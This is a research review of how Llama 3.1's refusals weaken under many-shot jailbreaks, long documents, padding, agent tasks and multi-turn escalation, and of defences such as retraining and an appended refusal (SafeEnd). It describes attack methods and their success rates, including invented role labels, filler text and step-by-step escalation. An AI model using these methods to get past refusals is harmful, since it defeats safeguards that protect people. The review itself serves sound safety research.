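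*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench requests and persona questions. Meta's post-training had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but with enough unsafe examples in the prompt, the estimated probability that the model was following the unsafe pattern still rose to its maximum. Like any test of the released model, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on short refusal examples. The Bayesian formula's fit also doesn't prove that language models weigh evidence in a Bayesian way, because formulas without that assumption, including the power law, fitted about equally well.

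In experiments with small models trained from scratch on artificial data, DPO changed more of what the models had learned about each pattern than SFT did, while light SFT mostly changed the starting odds. If large models behave like the small ones, Meta's defence, which probably depends on SFT, is more likely to raise the intercept than to reduce the slope.

Refusals learned from short requests are therefore present when a long prompt begins, and accumulating examples outweigh them. How much of the training seems to carry over depends on where the researcher measures it. Take two invented copies of a model, both with γ = 1 and d = 0.5. The baseline copy has b = 0 and the copy trained on short refusals has b = −6:

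| Shots | Baseline complies | Short-only model complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 98% | 12% |
| 36 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 98% |

The training prevents most violations at 16 shots and almost none at 100, although the difference in log odds is 6 at every length. A comparison at a single length could therefore suggest either that refusal transfers or that it doesn't. If the slopes also differed, one copy would have learned to give the examples less weight, which is separate from starting out more reluctant.

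Changing the prompt's format can also weaken refusal before the examples have any effect. When Anil and colleagues replaced the usual user and assistant labels, harmful answers became more likely but the slope stayed about the same. They suggest that the altered prompts may have looked too different from the refusal training data, in which case part of the refusal did not transfer.

### Adding text to the prompt

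If examples of compliance count as evidence for complying, examples of refusal should count as evidence against it. Anil and colleagues tested this by placing 20 harmful questions, each followed by a refusal, before the attack. With 205 compliant examples in the attack, its success rate fell only from 61% to 54%, roughly what one would expect when compliant examples outnumber refusals by ten to one. But short warnings before and after the attack, telling the model that it might face a trick and was free to refuse, reduced the rate to 2%. The number of examples alone doesn't explain why these warnings worked so much better than 20 refusals.

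Position may be part of the answer, since the refusals came before all the harmful examples and the second warning came after them. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding a single fixed example of safe behaviour at the end of the prompt. A developer who deploys Llama 3.1 could add either the warning or the example without retraining the model. Anil and colleagues didn't measure false refusals with the warning in place, so part of the drop to 2% could be due to the model becoming more cautious in general.

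## Did training on many-shot examples fix the problem?

Meta tried to train Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks without a warning in the prompt. It added supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples in which the model behaves safely after unsafe demonstrations. Meta reports that this significantly reduced the violation rate (VR), "effectively neutralizing the impact of longer context attacks" even with 256 shots. It also reports that the false refusal rate (FRR) and most measures of helpfulness changed little or not at all.

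"Neutralizing" could mean that the model almost never complies, even after 256 examples, or only that it complies no more often after 256 examples than after a few. A model that gave harmful answers to 40% of requests, regardless of the number of examples, would meet only the second standard. A graph of the violation rate against the number of examples would show which standard Meta met, but Meta didn't publish one.

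### Meta's many-shot benchmark

Each test prompt in Meta's benchmark begins with a synthetic chat history in which a user makes unsafe requests and an assistant complies. It ends with an unrelated prompt, and Meta checks whether the model responds to that prompt unsafely. Based on Anil and colleagues' results, using an unrelated final prompt may weaken the attack unless the history covers many kinds of harm. Meta doesn't say how many kinds it covers.

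Meta published results only for the 405B model. It reports that this model was safer than two competing products on this benchmark, and safer than one of them even without Llama Guard. Meta does not name the competitors because the benchmark is internal. It tested both as complete systems through an API, so they may include their own filters.

Meta did not measure false refusals on the many-shot benchmark because, it explains, the benchmark is adversarial by nature and so has no borderline prompts. Yet Meta also writes that the 405B had lower violation and false refusal rates than one competitor across both of its long-context benchmarks, and that it refused more harmless prompts than a second competitor. The false refusals in these comparisons can only come from the other long-context benchmark, which consists of questions about long documents. The claim that the training had little effect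 on the false refusal rate must likewise rest on borderline prompts from elsewhere.

A many-shot test without borderline prompts gives a perfect score to a model that refuses everything after an unsafe history. Such a model might also refuse a moderator who pastes in a long record of harmful chats and asks for a summary. Borderline prompts would be easy to write. For example, Meta's own question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend could follow 256 unsafe exchanges.

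### The released 8B model at 48 shots

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery attacked the released 8B chat model in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. Panickssery was also one of Anil's co-authors. They used four sets of examples. Harmful1, Harmful2 and Harmful3 consist of harmful requests with compliant answers, while Insults consists of harmless questions with insulting answers. For each set they tested 100 final questions, each after examples from the same set. Two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, judged whether the replies were appropriate. Averaged over the two judges, these are the shares of inappropriate replies:

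| Attack set | No examples | 4 shots | Longest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 45% (48 shots) |
| Harmful2 | 1% | 6.5% | 29% (48 shots) |
| Harmful3 | 1.5% | 3% | 21.5% (28 shots) |
| Insults | 2% | 42% | 96.5% (48 shots) |

The model nearly always behaved well when the prompt contained only the request, and adding four examples of compliance changed little on the three harmful sets. With 48 examples, it answered between a quarter and a half of the requests in Harmful1 and Harmful2. Meta's training did not neutralize the attack on this model in the stronger sense.

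Ackerman and Panickssery give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens and chose 48 shots as the most that would reliably fit. But Meta specifies 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1, and 8,192 is the figure for the April release. Ackerman and Panickssery more likely misstated the window than tested the wrong model, since they name Llama 3.1 throughout and refer to its documentation. If so, the attack needed only about a sixteenth of the available space. If they did test the April model, their results don't show whether Meta's countermeasure worked, because Meta describes it only for the July models.

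A second team found the same weakness in Llama 3.1 8B. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues report that their many-shot attacks succeeded for 63.5% of requests from HarmBench and 74.8% of those from AdvBench, both public collections.

### Can both results be right?

Meta claims that the added examples reduced failures, which may be true even with a 45% failure rate. Without them, the same model might, for example, have failed 90% of the time. Still, a reader of Meta's account would hardly expect so many failures after 48 shots, so the difference between that account and this result needs an explanation.

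Model size is a plausible explanation. Meta found its 8B models harder to make safe than its 70B models and used different mixes of safety data for different sizes, so it may have trained the 8B on more or fewer many-shot examples than the 405B. In Chen and colleagues' tests, many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests succeeded only about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 12.1% against DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model far larger than 8B. But those models differ from Llama 3.1 8B in much more than size, and within the Claude 2.0 family the larger models learned faster from harmful examples. Someone with enough hardware could test this by running the same prompts on all three sizes of Llama 3.1.

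Ackerman and Panickssery also used different prompts from Meta's. They took the final question from the same set as the examples, which makes the pattern easier to continue than in Meta's benchmark, where the ending is unrelated to the examples. Meta may also have built its benchmark and its training examples in a similar way. If so, a good score on the benchmark would show that the model learned to resist prompts built that way, but prompts built differently might still work.

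The kind of harm explains the worst figure in the table, which is for the Insults set, but not the figures for the other three sets. The final question in the Insults set is harmless, so the model should simply answer it politely. Refusal training gives the model no direct practice at that. The histories in Meta's training examples consist of unsafe requests and unsafe replies, and a model trained to resist those won't necessarily resist a rude tone.

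A stricter standard of judgement is the least likely explanation. Ackerman and Panickssery asked their judges whether a reply "goes against typical LLM safety post-training", which is vaguer than Meta's written policy. But the replies they print as examples of failure clearly give the harmful help the user asked for. Chen and colleagues used Meta's own classifier, Llama Guard 3, as their main judge and counted even more successful attacks, though their rates aren't directly comparable with those in the table because they used different requests.

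One of Chen and colleagues' results fits the weaker reading of Meta's claim. As they increased the attack from 32 to 256 shots, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 64 shots, while the rate for Qwen2.5 7B, a model of similar size from Alibaba, rose steadily from 22.0% to 39.5%. Longer attacks on the Llama model may therefore have gained nothing from their extra length, but most attacks were already succeeding. The 8B model might also simply be bad at following very long prompts. These figures need some caution because the main table gives 63.5% for Llama and 39.5% for Qwen as results at 32 shots, while the text places them at 64 and 256 shots respectively. The table may contain each model's worst result.

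### A second round of training

Ackerman and Panickssery then trained the released model further on examples of the attack to see whether this would fix the vulnerability that remained after Meta's training. Unlike Meta, they describe their data and procedure in some detail.

Each attack example was a question from Harmful1 or Insults, preceded by 8 to 49 other exchanges from Harmful1 or 8 to 65 from Insults. Both sets contain a good and a bad answer to every question. The preceding exchanges used the bad answers, and the reply to the final question was the good one. There were 24 examples for each number of preceding exchanges, each with a different final question. If every length in the two ranges was used, that makes 2,400 attack examples out of about 4,000 examples in total.

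Half of the attack examples used Llama's real role markers. The other half put the fake conversation inside one user message, with made-up labels for the two speakers. Some examples changed these labels partway through. The made-up labels imitate an attack on a hosted model, where the company can remove the real markers from anything a user types, which Ackerman and Panickssery call input sanitization. An attacker then has to invent substitutes.

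The remaining data preserved the model's other abilities. It included everyday and scientific conversations of up to 40 exchanges, and number sequences that the model had to continue from examples in the prompt. Without these sequences, the model could have learned to ignore examples altogether.

In the attack examples, only the final safe reply counted towards the loss, so the model was not trained to produce the harmful answers before it. In ordinary conversations, all the assistant's replies counted. Training updated every layer and made one pass through the data, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so each step changed the weights very little. In pilot runs, the error on unseen examples stopped improving at about 4,000 training examples.

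The next table gives the share of inappropriate replies to the longest attacks, again averaged over the two judges:

| Attack set | Released model, real markers | Released model, invented labels | Retrained model, real markers | Retrained model, invented labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

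The training did not use Harmful2 or Harmful3, so the improvement carried over to harmful requests from other sources. Invented labels alone stopped nearly all the harmful answers from the released model. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because the 8B model is too weak to interpret unfamiliar labels, in which case the labels would protect a larger model less.

In the released model, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the harmful answers fell steadily as the number of examples rose from 0 to 48, as the power law predicts. After retraining, the NLL fell much more slowly and in many cases stayed level, so each added example did less to make a harmful answer more likely.

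### Why the slope changed this time

Anil and colleagues had also trained on many-shot attacks and found that the line rose while its slope stayed the same. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their different result to the examples with invented labels. They write that without these examples, the retrained model did not generalize beyond its training set. This makes some sense, because a model that sees the attack in only one format can learn to distrust that format instead of the pattern.

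Invented labels can't be enough by themselves, though. *Role embeddings*, an earlier interim report on experiments with Llama 3, describes a similar attempt with about 2,000 examples whose attacks all used invented labels. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights and left the original network unchanged. The training sometimes made the model more vulnerable to the insulting examples. They suspect that style was the cause, because Claude had written much of the training data as well as the insulting replies, and the model had learned to write like Claude.

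The interim report proposed marking every token with a vector that shows whether the user or the assistant wrote it. This flattened the slope more than retraining alone, but the model also learned less from examples in the number sequences. The advantage disappeared with the later training data. Ackerman and Panickssery tried many versions of the idea, but none reliably beat retraining alone.

The studies also differ, perhaps more importantly, in the length of the training attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with at most ten examples and tested with up to 30, so their model had to resist attacks longer than any in its training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with as many as 49 or 65 examples and tested with up to 48, so their flat lines don't show that resistance extends to attacks longer than those in training. Both findings would make sense if training on the attack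 worked at the lengths it covered and became less effective beyond them.

All of these experiments used SFT on safe behaviour after unsafe demonstrations, but the results ranged from greater vulnerability to almost complete resistance, so the outcome depends heavily on the details of the training. Meta also used this kind of training, but the corresponding details are missing.

The retraining is closer to a test of refusal transfer than any attack on the released model, because the two versions differ only in the additional training. But no third version was trained on 4,000 additional examples without the attacks, so extra safety training in general could explain part of the improvement. Evidence against this is that the two versions behaved almost identically when harmful requests came without examples. This suggests that the retraining mostly taught the model to refuse after unsafe examples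 and had little effect on its other refusals.

### What the retraining cost

Ackerman and Panickssery tested whether the retrained model refused more of everything. They used OR-Bench, a public collection of requests that includes harmless ones that look dangerous, and tested the model on 200 of these harmless requests and 200 truly harmful ones. The retrained model refused the harmful requests at least as often as before and wrongly refused significantly fewer of the harmless ones. The ordinary conversations in the training data may have helped.

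These requests came without a preceding attack, however, so OR-Bench doesn't measure false refusals after an unsafe history either. The Insults examples trained the model to answer harmless questions politely after many bad replies, which should discourage it from refusing whenever the history looks suspicious. But the judges were asked only whether a reply was inappropriate, so they might have accepted an unnecessary refusal.

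The retrained model could still learn from useful examples. In one test, it saw strings of sixteen zeros and ones, each translated into the words "odds" and "evens", with no explanation of the rule. With 1 to 64 examples, it did essentially as well as the released model. On MT-Bench, which scores answers to open-ended questions over two turns, the average fell from 7.85 to 7.73 after retraining, a difference well within what chance could produce.

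The retrained model did clearly worse only in long harmless conversations. When the judges saw the two models' replies side by side, they preferred the released model's in 52% to 59% of cases and the retrained model's in 18% to 23%. The retrained model explained less and used fewer lists. When the judges assessed each reply separately, they found no significant difference in appropriateness. But after a long series of refusals, they tended to prefer the retrained model's next refusal, which was more specific to the request and less abrupt. Ackerman and Panickssery expect the loss of style to shrink if a developer includes their examples in normal post-training, alongside more varied conversations.

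### Back to 256 shots

On Harmful1 the line did not flatten completely, so a long enough attack should work again. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers begin to appear on this set when their NLL falls to about 1.0. This is presumably an average per token, since an NLL of 1.0 for a complete answer would mean a 37% chance of producing that exact wording. They inferred the threshold from two results for the released model, which gave good replies 94% of the time after four shots with real markers and almost always after 48 shots with invented labels.

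If the retrained model's line continues at the same slope, it reaches this threshold at about 256 (2⁸) shots, the length of the longest attack for which Meta reports a result. A 256-shot prompt would take about 32,000 tokens, which Ackerman and Panickssery describe as four times the model's context window. Meta specifies a window of 128,000 tokens, however, so the prompt would fill a quarter of it, and about a thousand exchanges of this size would fit.

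The estimate extends the line to more than five times the longest attack they tested, and there is little evidence for the threshold. In support of extending the line, Anil and colleagues saw no bend in the lines for larger models up to hundreds of shots. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if the problem does appear, training on longer attacks might solve it. Llama 3.1's design allows this, since its context window can hold much longer training examples than they used.

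### One refusal at the end of the prompt

Chen and colleagues' method, SafeEnd, adds a fixed text after the user's final request, just before the model replies. The text consists of a harmful request and a refusal, and adding it doesn't change the model's weights. It cut the success rate of many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B from 63.5% to 4.2% on HarmBench requests and from 74.8% to 4.5% on AdvBench requests. The rate stayed at about 4% or lower in attacks of up to 256 shots.

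The refusal's effect depends almost entirely on its position. On HarmBench, the same refusal reduced the attack success rate only to 58.0% when placed at the start of the prompt and to 42.5% when placed in the middle of the attack. This fits the result from Anil and colleagues, who placed 20 refusals before an attack and saw only a weak effect.

Chen and colleagues derived the method from a theory about the attack. They tracked the activations, the numbers inside the network, for one harmful request as they put more unsafe examples before it. With a single example, the activations lay among those of other harmful requests. By 16 examples they had moved into the region of harmless ones. The theory treats this drift as a temporary form of fine-tuning. In slightly simplified notation, the change in the activations Z for a request x after N examples is

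ΔZ ≈ −(η/N) Σ ∇Z(x) · ∇L(example i)

where L is the loss on an example's harmful answer and η is the size of a training step. The right-hand side is what Z would change by if the model took one small training step on the N examples. A safe example should then push the activations back.

The drift is interesting, but the theory explains less than it seems to. Chen and colleagues define the activations after N examples as those of a fine-tuned model, so their formula assumes the equivalence they set out to prove. The formula also divides by N, so if all the examples push in the same direction, 200 of them produce the same shift as two unless η grows with N. But the theory needs to explain why the attack gets stronger as N grows. And because Llama processes text from left to right, a refusal placed after the request can't change the activations already computed for the request, only what comes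 next. SafeEnd's success is better evidence that recent text strongly influences the reply than that the theory is correct.

The side effects were small in the tests. On two sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, wrong refusals rose from 9.0% to 9.2% and from 8.0% to 8.4%. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge and long documents fell by half a point or less. The additional text took about 0.05 seconds to process in a 64-shot prompt.

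For comparison, Chen and colleagues also tested MTSA and MUSE, which fine-tune a model to resist attacks spread over several turns. MTSA reduced the success rate of many-shot attacks on HarmBench requests to 28.0%, and MUSE reduced it to 25.0%. Safety training on adversarial conversations seems to have partly carried over to many-shot prompts. MUSE may owe some of its gain to general caution, since its rate of wrong refusals on the two harmless sets rose to 28.0% and 17.0%. Ackerman and Panickssery got much lower attack success rates by training on the attack itself, though with different requests and judges, so the MTSA and MUSE results don't show a limit to what training can do.

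SafeEnd and retraining suit different situations. A company that offers Llama 3.1 through its own website can add the refusal to every prompt and remove role markers from users' messages. Someone who downloads the model and writes their own prompts can skip both steps. The effects of retraining remain in the weights when others copy them, so retraining also protects users whose software adds no safeguards. But it offers little protection against a determined person who has the weights because, as Ackerman and Panickssery point out, further fine-tuning can remove any safety training from an open-weight model.

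## Do refusals hold when the prompt contains a long document?

Most people who write long prompts paste in a report or a few articles and ask for something based on them. A long prompt might weaken refusals in three ways. It can contain invented conversations that serve as unsafe examples, whose pattern the model may continue. It can contain a document relevant to a harmful request, such as one with facts the user wants to misuse. Or it can contain harmless, unrelated filler that only makes the prompt longer. Meta's training against many-shot attacks targets unsafe examples, so even complete success there would not show whether refusals hold when the prompt contains documents or filler.

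### Meta's document benchmark

Meta tests Llama 3's safety on long documents with an internal benchmark called DocQA (document question answering). Each test gives the model a long document containing information that someone could misuse, along with prompts related to it, to see whether the model replies less safely when a prompt relates to the document. In the one example Meta prints, the document describes a paramilitary organization and the user wants to manipulate the group.

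On DocQA, Llama 3 405B had lower violation and false refusal rates than one competing system, whether or not it was used with Llama Guard. It was significantly safer than a second competitor but refused more harmless prompts.

Meta doesn't report how the 405B model responds to the same prompts without the document. A low violation rate could therefore mean either that the document doesn't weaken the model's refusals or that the prompts were easy to refuse. Meta also gives no DocQA results for the 8B and 70B models and doesn't state how long the documents are.

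### The same request with and without its document

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, made the comparison that is missing from DocQA. Their annotators searched the web for documents on sensitive subjects such as fraud and stalking. For each document they wrote three instructions and kept the one most likely to draw out an unsafe reply. This produced 1,543 test cases with an average of 5,424 words. Sixteen models received each instruction alone and with its document. These are the safety rates of five of them:

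| Model | Instruction alone | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.6% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

Every model did worse with the document, and Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop of all sixteen, at nearly 61 percentage points.

The two columns don't follow quite the same rule, however. Lu and colleagues ran each long prompt twice, with the instruction before the document and then after it, and counted the case as safe only if both replies were. The instruction alone needed one safe reply. To see how much this could matter, suppose that the 8B never gave two unsafe replies to the same case. Then 13.4% of cases had two safe replies and 86.6% had one, so the share of safe replies was

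13.4% + 86.6% ÷ 2 = 56.7%

Even on this generous assumption, the 8B scored much lower than the 74.2% it reached without documents. The same calculation for the 70B gives 63.0%, which is higher than its score without documents, so the stricter rule could in principle explain that model's entire decline.

A further experiment makes this unlikely. Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with long documents, split the documents into paragraphs and built shorter versions from the most relevant ones. Both Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew from 100 words to more than 8,000. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost most of their safety within the first 500 words and changed little after that.

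They also replaced the documents with unrelated ones or with random words. All four models were least safe with the related documents. But the type of text made fairly little difference for the two Llama models, so having any long text in the prompt seems to cause much of their decline in safety. One possible reason is that nearly all the long examples in Meta's helpfulness data called for doing what the user asked.

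Part of the gap may be an artefact of the short test. If an instruction to summarize or rewrite something comes without the text, the model can reply safely by asking for it. But the models also became much less safe on tasks that don't depend on a supplied text. In role-playing, for example, the average safety rate fell from 83.9% to 47.8%.

Safety on short prompts predicted safety on long ones for the closed models, but hardly at all for the open ones. In the published scores, the rank correlation between the two is 0.90 for the eight closed models and 0.10 for the eight open ones, where 1 means the rankings agree perfectly and values close to 0 mean they are unrelated. Both groups are small. Among the Llama models, the 8B was safer than the 70B on short instructions but less safe with documents, so a developer who chose between them on the short test would have picked the less safe one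 for use with documents. Because all the instructions were meant to elicit unsafe replies, the benchmark can't show whether the safer models also refused more harmless requests.

### Training on safe replies to long prompts

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the same name, *LongSafety*, to a set of training data. It contains about 17,000 long prompts with safe replies, averaging 40,900 tokens. Five of its eight tasks combine a harmless context with a harmful or misleading question. Two place harmful passages in an otherwise harmless context, and one uses contexts that are harmful throughout.

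The team fine-tuned six released chat models on this data, including Llama 3.1 8B. Each model trained on about 8,000 examples of up to 32,000 tokens, in 1,000 steps of eight examples. A separate test, LongSafetyBench, has about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on ten tasks, five of which do not occur in the training data. The options typically represent failing to understand the task, failing to find the relevant information, noticing the harm but replying unsafely, and replying safely.

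The scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long-context safety (safe option chosen) | 43.2 | 50.6 |
| Short-context safety (average of two tests) | 41.1 | 51.9 |
| Ability on short tasks (average) | 58.2 | 62.4 |
| Ability on long tasks (average) | 35.2 | 36.7 |

The model's score on SALAD-Bench, a collection of requests disguised by known attack methods, rose from 5.9 to 27.6, while its score on the other short-context safety test barely changed. Its average ability did not fall.

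The long-context result looks different when the options are counted separately. Before training, Llama chose one of the two options that show awareness of harm in 63.0% of cases and the safe one of those two in 43.2%, so in 19.8% it recognized the harm but still chose the unsafe reply. After training, these figures were 72.4%, 50.6% and 21.8%. Among the cases where Llama recognized the harm, the share of safe replies barely changed, from 69% to 70%. At least for this model, training seems to have improved recognition of harm more than how often it refuses once it recognizes the harm.

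Huang and colleagues also built a short version of their data, with the same questions and replies but without the long contexts. This makes the study the closest available to the controlled test that Meta did not publish. They mixed each safety dataset in equal parts with LongAlign, a set of ordinary long tasks, so that every retrained model practised using long prompts:

| Safety data added to Llama 3.1 8B | Long-context safety | SALAD-Bench |
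|---|---|---|
| None (released model, no LongAlign) | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| HH-RLHF, an existing short dataset | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| BeaverTails, an existing short dataset | 46.4 | 2.9 |
| LongSafety questions without their contexts | 50.4 | 13.8 |
| LongSafety with its contexts | 54.5 | 33.7 |

From these results they conclude that short safety data plus general long-context training cannot replace safety data with long contexts. The full version did score best, raising the score by 11.3 points, but the short version raised it by 7.2, so about 64% of the improvement occurred without any long safety examples. For Qwen2.5 7B the share was 62%. The topics of the safety examples apparently mattered more than their length, since the two existing short datasets achieved much less.

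These percentages are rough. The table has no model trained on LongAlign alone, so LongAlign might account for some of the gain in every row. Llama's share falls to 58% with the HH-RLHF model as the baseline, and to 49% with the BeaverTails model. The full version's 4.1-point advantage is also not much larger than chance could produce with 1,000 questions. Adding LongAlign to the full dataset raised Llama's score by about four points but lowered Qwen's by about three, so changing the mixture alone can shift scores by this much.

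All the copies also started from a chat model that Meta had already trained to refuse, so the experiment measures the effect of adding short data rather than the effect of refusal training from the beginning. Choosing a safe answer from a list is also easier than writing one. Llama's score on tasks included in the training data barely changed (from 40.6 to 41.1), while its score on the other tasks rose from 44.9 to 56.9. Memorizing the training tasks would produce the opposite pattern, and the result is hard to explain in any other way.

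Huang and colleagues' main results include no false refusal rate, so a rise in refusals of harmless requests could go unnoticed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) examines harmful goals that a model must find in a long text or piece together from fragments. Two safety-tuned versions of a 7B reasoning model always replied safely when the goal was stated in one place, but were less reliable when they had to infer it. The tuning also raised refusals of harmless short requests from 1.6% to 41.2% in one version and 36.4% in the other.

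### Can harmless filler weaken a refusal?

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested models including Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on 50 harmful requests that the models refused when asked directly. They placed up to 128,000 tokens of text before each request, varying whether it consisted of harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, essays or meaningless placeholder text.

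They conclude that prompt length mainly determines whether an attack works. In the Llama models, prompts filled with harmless exchanges led to harmful replies at least as often as prompts filled with harmful exchanges, and prompts filled with essays or placeholder text did so more often. This doesn't fit the idea that a many-shot attack works only by showing the model a pattern of compliance.

In the main experiments, however, these prompts opened with a jailbreak instruction, which tells the model that its restrictions no longer apply. When they opened with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant, the models mostly resisted, except near the maximum length. Filler therefore made an existing attack more effective, but there is much less evidence that it defeats refusals by itself.

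Longer prompts also did not always make attacks more successful. With harmful exchanges in the prompt, attacks on most models reached an early peak at 512 to 1,024 tokens, became less successful, and recovered near 128,000. With essays, the early peak came between roughly 4,000 and 16,000 tokens. A test at one intermediate length could miss both ranges where attacks succeed more often.

Kim and colleagues also tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no refusal training. As the pattern theory predicts, harmful exchanges made harmful replies more likely, and harmless ones did not. The chat version resisted harmful exchanges better than the base model but was more vulnerable after harmless ones. Meta's training on unsafe demonstrations may have taught the chat model to treat them as a warning sign, which harmless text doesn't contain. This is a guess, because Meta changed much else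 between the base and chat versions.

With a plain instruction, Kim and colleagues saw little effect below the maximum length, whereas Lu and colleagues measured large losses of safety at a few thousand words. The choice of requests may explain much of the difference, because long prompts may be less likely to weaken refusals of clearly harmful requests. Kim and colleagues removed any request that a model would answer when given the request alone, which left only clearly harmful ones. Lu and colleagues included biased opinions and sensitive political subjects, where it is less obvious what a model should refuse.

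### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding before or after the descriptions of harmful and harmless agent tasks from AgentHarm, a public benchmark. They used detailed tasks that all the models could complete without padding. They recorded the refusal rate, a harm score for how much of a harmful task the agent completed, and the equivalent score for harmless tasks.

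The four models reacted in different ways to random padding placed after the task:

| Model | Refusal rate | Completion of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, at least by half | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Dipped slightly, then jumped near the maximum length | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further |

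The abstract gives Grok 4 Fast's final refusal rate as about 10%, but the text of the results describes it as half the original 80%. None of the models is a Llama, and the hosting companies' filters may have affected some results.

Long prompts don't always weaken refusals. GPT-5's harm score was low for short prompts and decreased slightly as they got longer. We can't tell from the experiment whether this is due to training on long prompts, general ability or something else about the model. GPT-5 refused unusually often, so it might also refuse harmless tasks at the longest lengths.

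The type and position of the padding also affected performance. In the two models compared for position, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. GPT-4.1-nano performed better with ordinary prose than with random tokens, and worst with descriptions of other tasks. A single figure for 200,000 tokens therefore describes performance with one type and position of padding, not the model's performance at that length in general.

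### Is the model less safe or just less able?

Long prompts might make a model worse at everything, including harmful tasks. In that case a falling refusal rate would be less alarming than it looks. For an agent, the amount of harm depends on both quantities:

completed harm ≈ (1 − refusal rate) × success rate when it tries

If an agent is about as good at harmful tasks as at harmless ones, the share of harmful tasks it completes can be estimated by multiplying the share it doesn't refuse by its score on harmless tasks. For GPT-4.1-nano, this gives 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 without padding and 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24 with 200,000 tokens of padding. Hadeliya and colleagues also observed a threefold fall in completed harmful tasks. Refusals alone would have reduced the figure by 37% and lost ability alone by 50%, so lost ability was the larger cause.

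Grok 4 Fast refused less often but did not complete more harmful tasks, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer finish even the harmless ones. DeepSeek-V3.1 is more worrying because its ability held up fairly well, and its harm score rose at padding lengths of up to 50,000 tokens, where it refused slightly less. A drop in refusals is most dangerous in a model that handles long prompts well, and developers are working to improve that ability.

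Llama 3.1 does lose ability in long prompts. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put irrelevant text between the two parts of multiple-choice questions. At 30,000 tokens, the 8B chat model could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, but its accuracy had dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when blank spaces replaced the irrelevant text, so distraction isn't the only cause. Much of the loss on their tasks occurred within 7,000 tokens, roughly the length of Lu and colleagues' average document.

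Answers about documents also become less reliable as the prompt gets longer. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) generated documents from a database of invented facts, so that a program could check every answer. Roig tested 35 models, including all three sizes of Llama 3.1, and found that the share of fabricated answers rose steeply with prompt length. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which has an interest in business uses of such models, but the automatic scoring leaves little room for judgement.

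Models can also refuse more often because they lose ability as prompts get longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models' accuracy, rather than their safety, with questions based on a false premise. The share of these questions that Claude Haiku declined to answer rose from 0% at 2,000 tokens to 89.6% at 128,000. A researcher who counted only refusals might mistake this for greater caution. Hadeliya and colleagues similarly suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the refusals they recorded.

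However, a loss of ability is a poor explanation for the Llama results in Lu and colleagues' benchmark. Their judge looked for unsafe content in the replies, and a confused model would write less of it, so its safety rate would rise. The 8B model's rate instead fell by 61 points, which means it could still read the document and write what the user wanted.

The model may have lost the ability to recognize that a request was harmful. That would fit Huang and colleagues' finding that retraining mainly helped Llama recognize harm. *LongGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers for a related problem by placing a short passage, already labelled safe or unsafe, in a long neutral text and checking whether the classifier still labels it correctly. The passage makes up a smaller share of the longer input, and the length itself may make the classifier less stable. If Llama Guard 3 is less accurate on long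 inputs, a developer can't rely on it to catch harmful requests that the chat model fails to refuse when the prompt contains a long document.

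## Do refusals hold over a conversation of several turns?

Even a short conversation can weaken a model's refusals. Meta's red team found that multi-turn conversations mostly led to more harmful outputs. In one attack, the tester starts with a fairly harmless request and asks for more extreme content step by step. Once the model began writing violating content, it could have difficulty returning to safe behaviour. If it refused, the tester could switch to another attack. Meta expects this problem to become more common as context windows grow.

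Meta gives no figures for these findings and no separate violation rate for the multi-turn prompts in its benchmarks. It is also unclear whether Meta trained on such conversations.

Earlier turns matter because the model's input includes its own replies. For example, a user might ask for a firm letter about a neighbour's noise and then request a series of small changes that turn it into a threat. A message such as "make it a little colder" looks harmless on its own, but it refers to a harmful draft that the model itself wrote.

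In Ackerman and Panickssery's many-shot tests, four examples of compliance hardly changed how often Llama 3.1 8B answered harmful requests. The last turn of a five-turn conversation follows only four earlier replies, so the assistant's past cooperation alone probably does little to weaken its refusals. The content of those replies is likely to matter more.

### Meta's automated attacker

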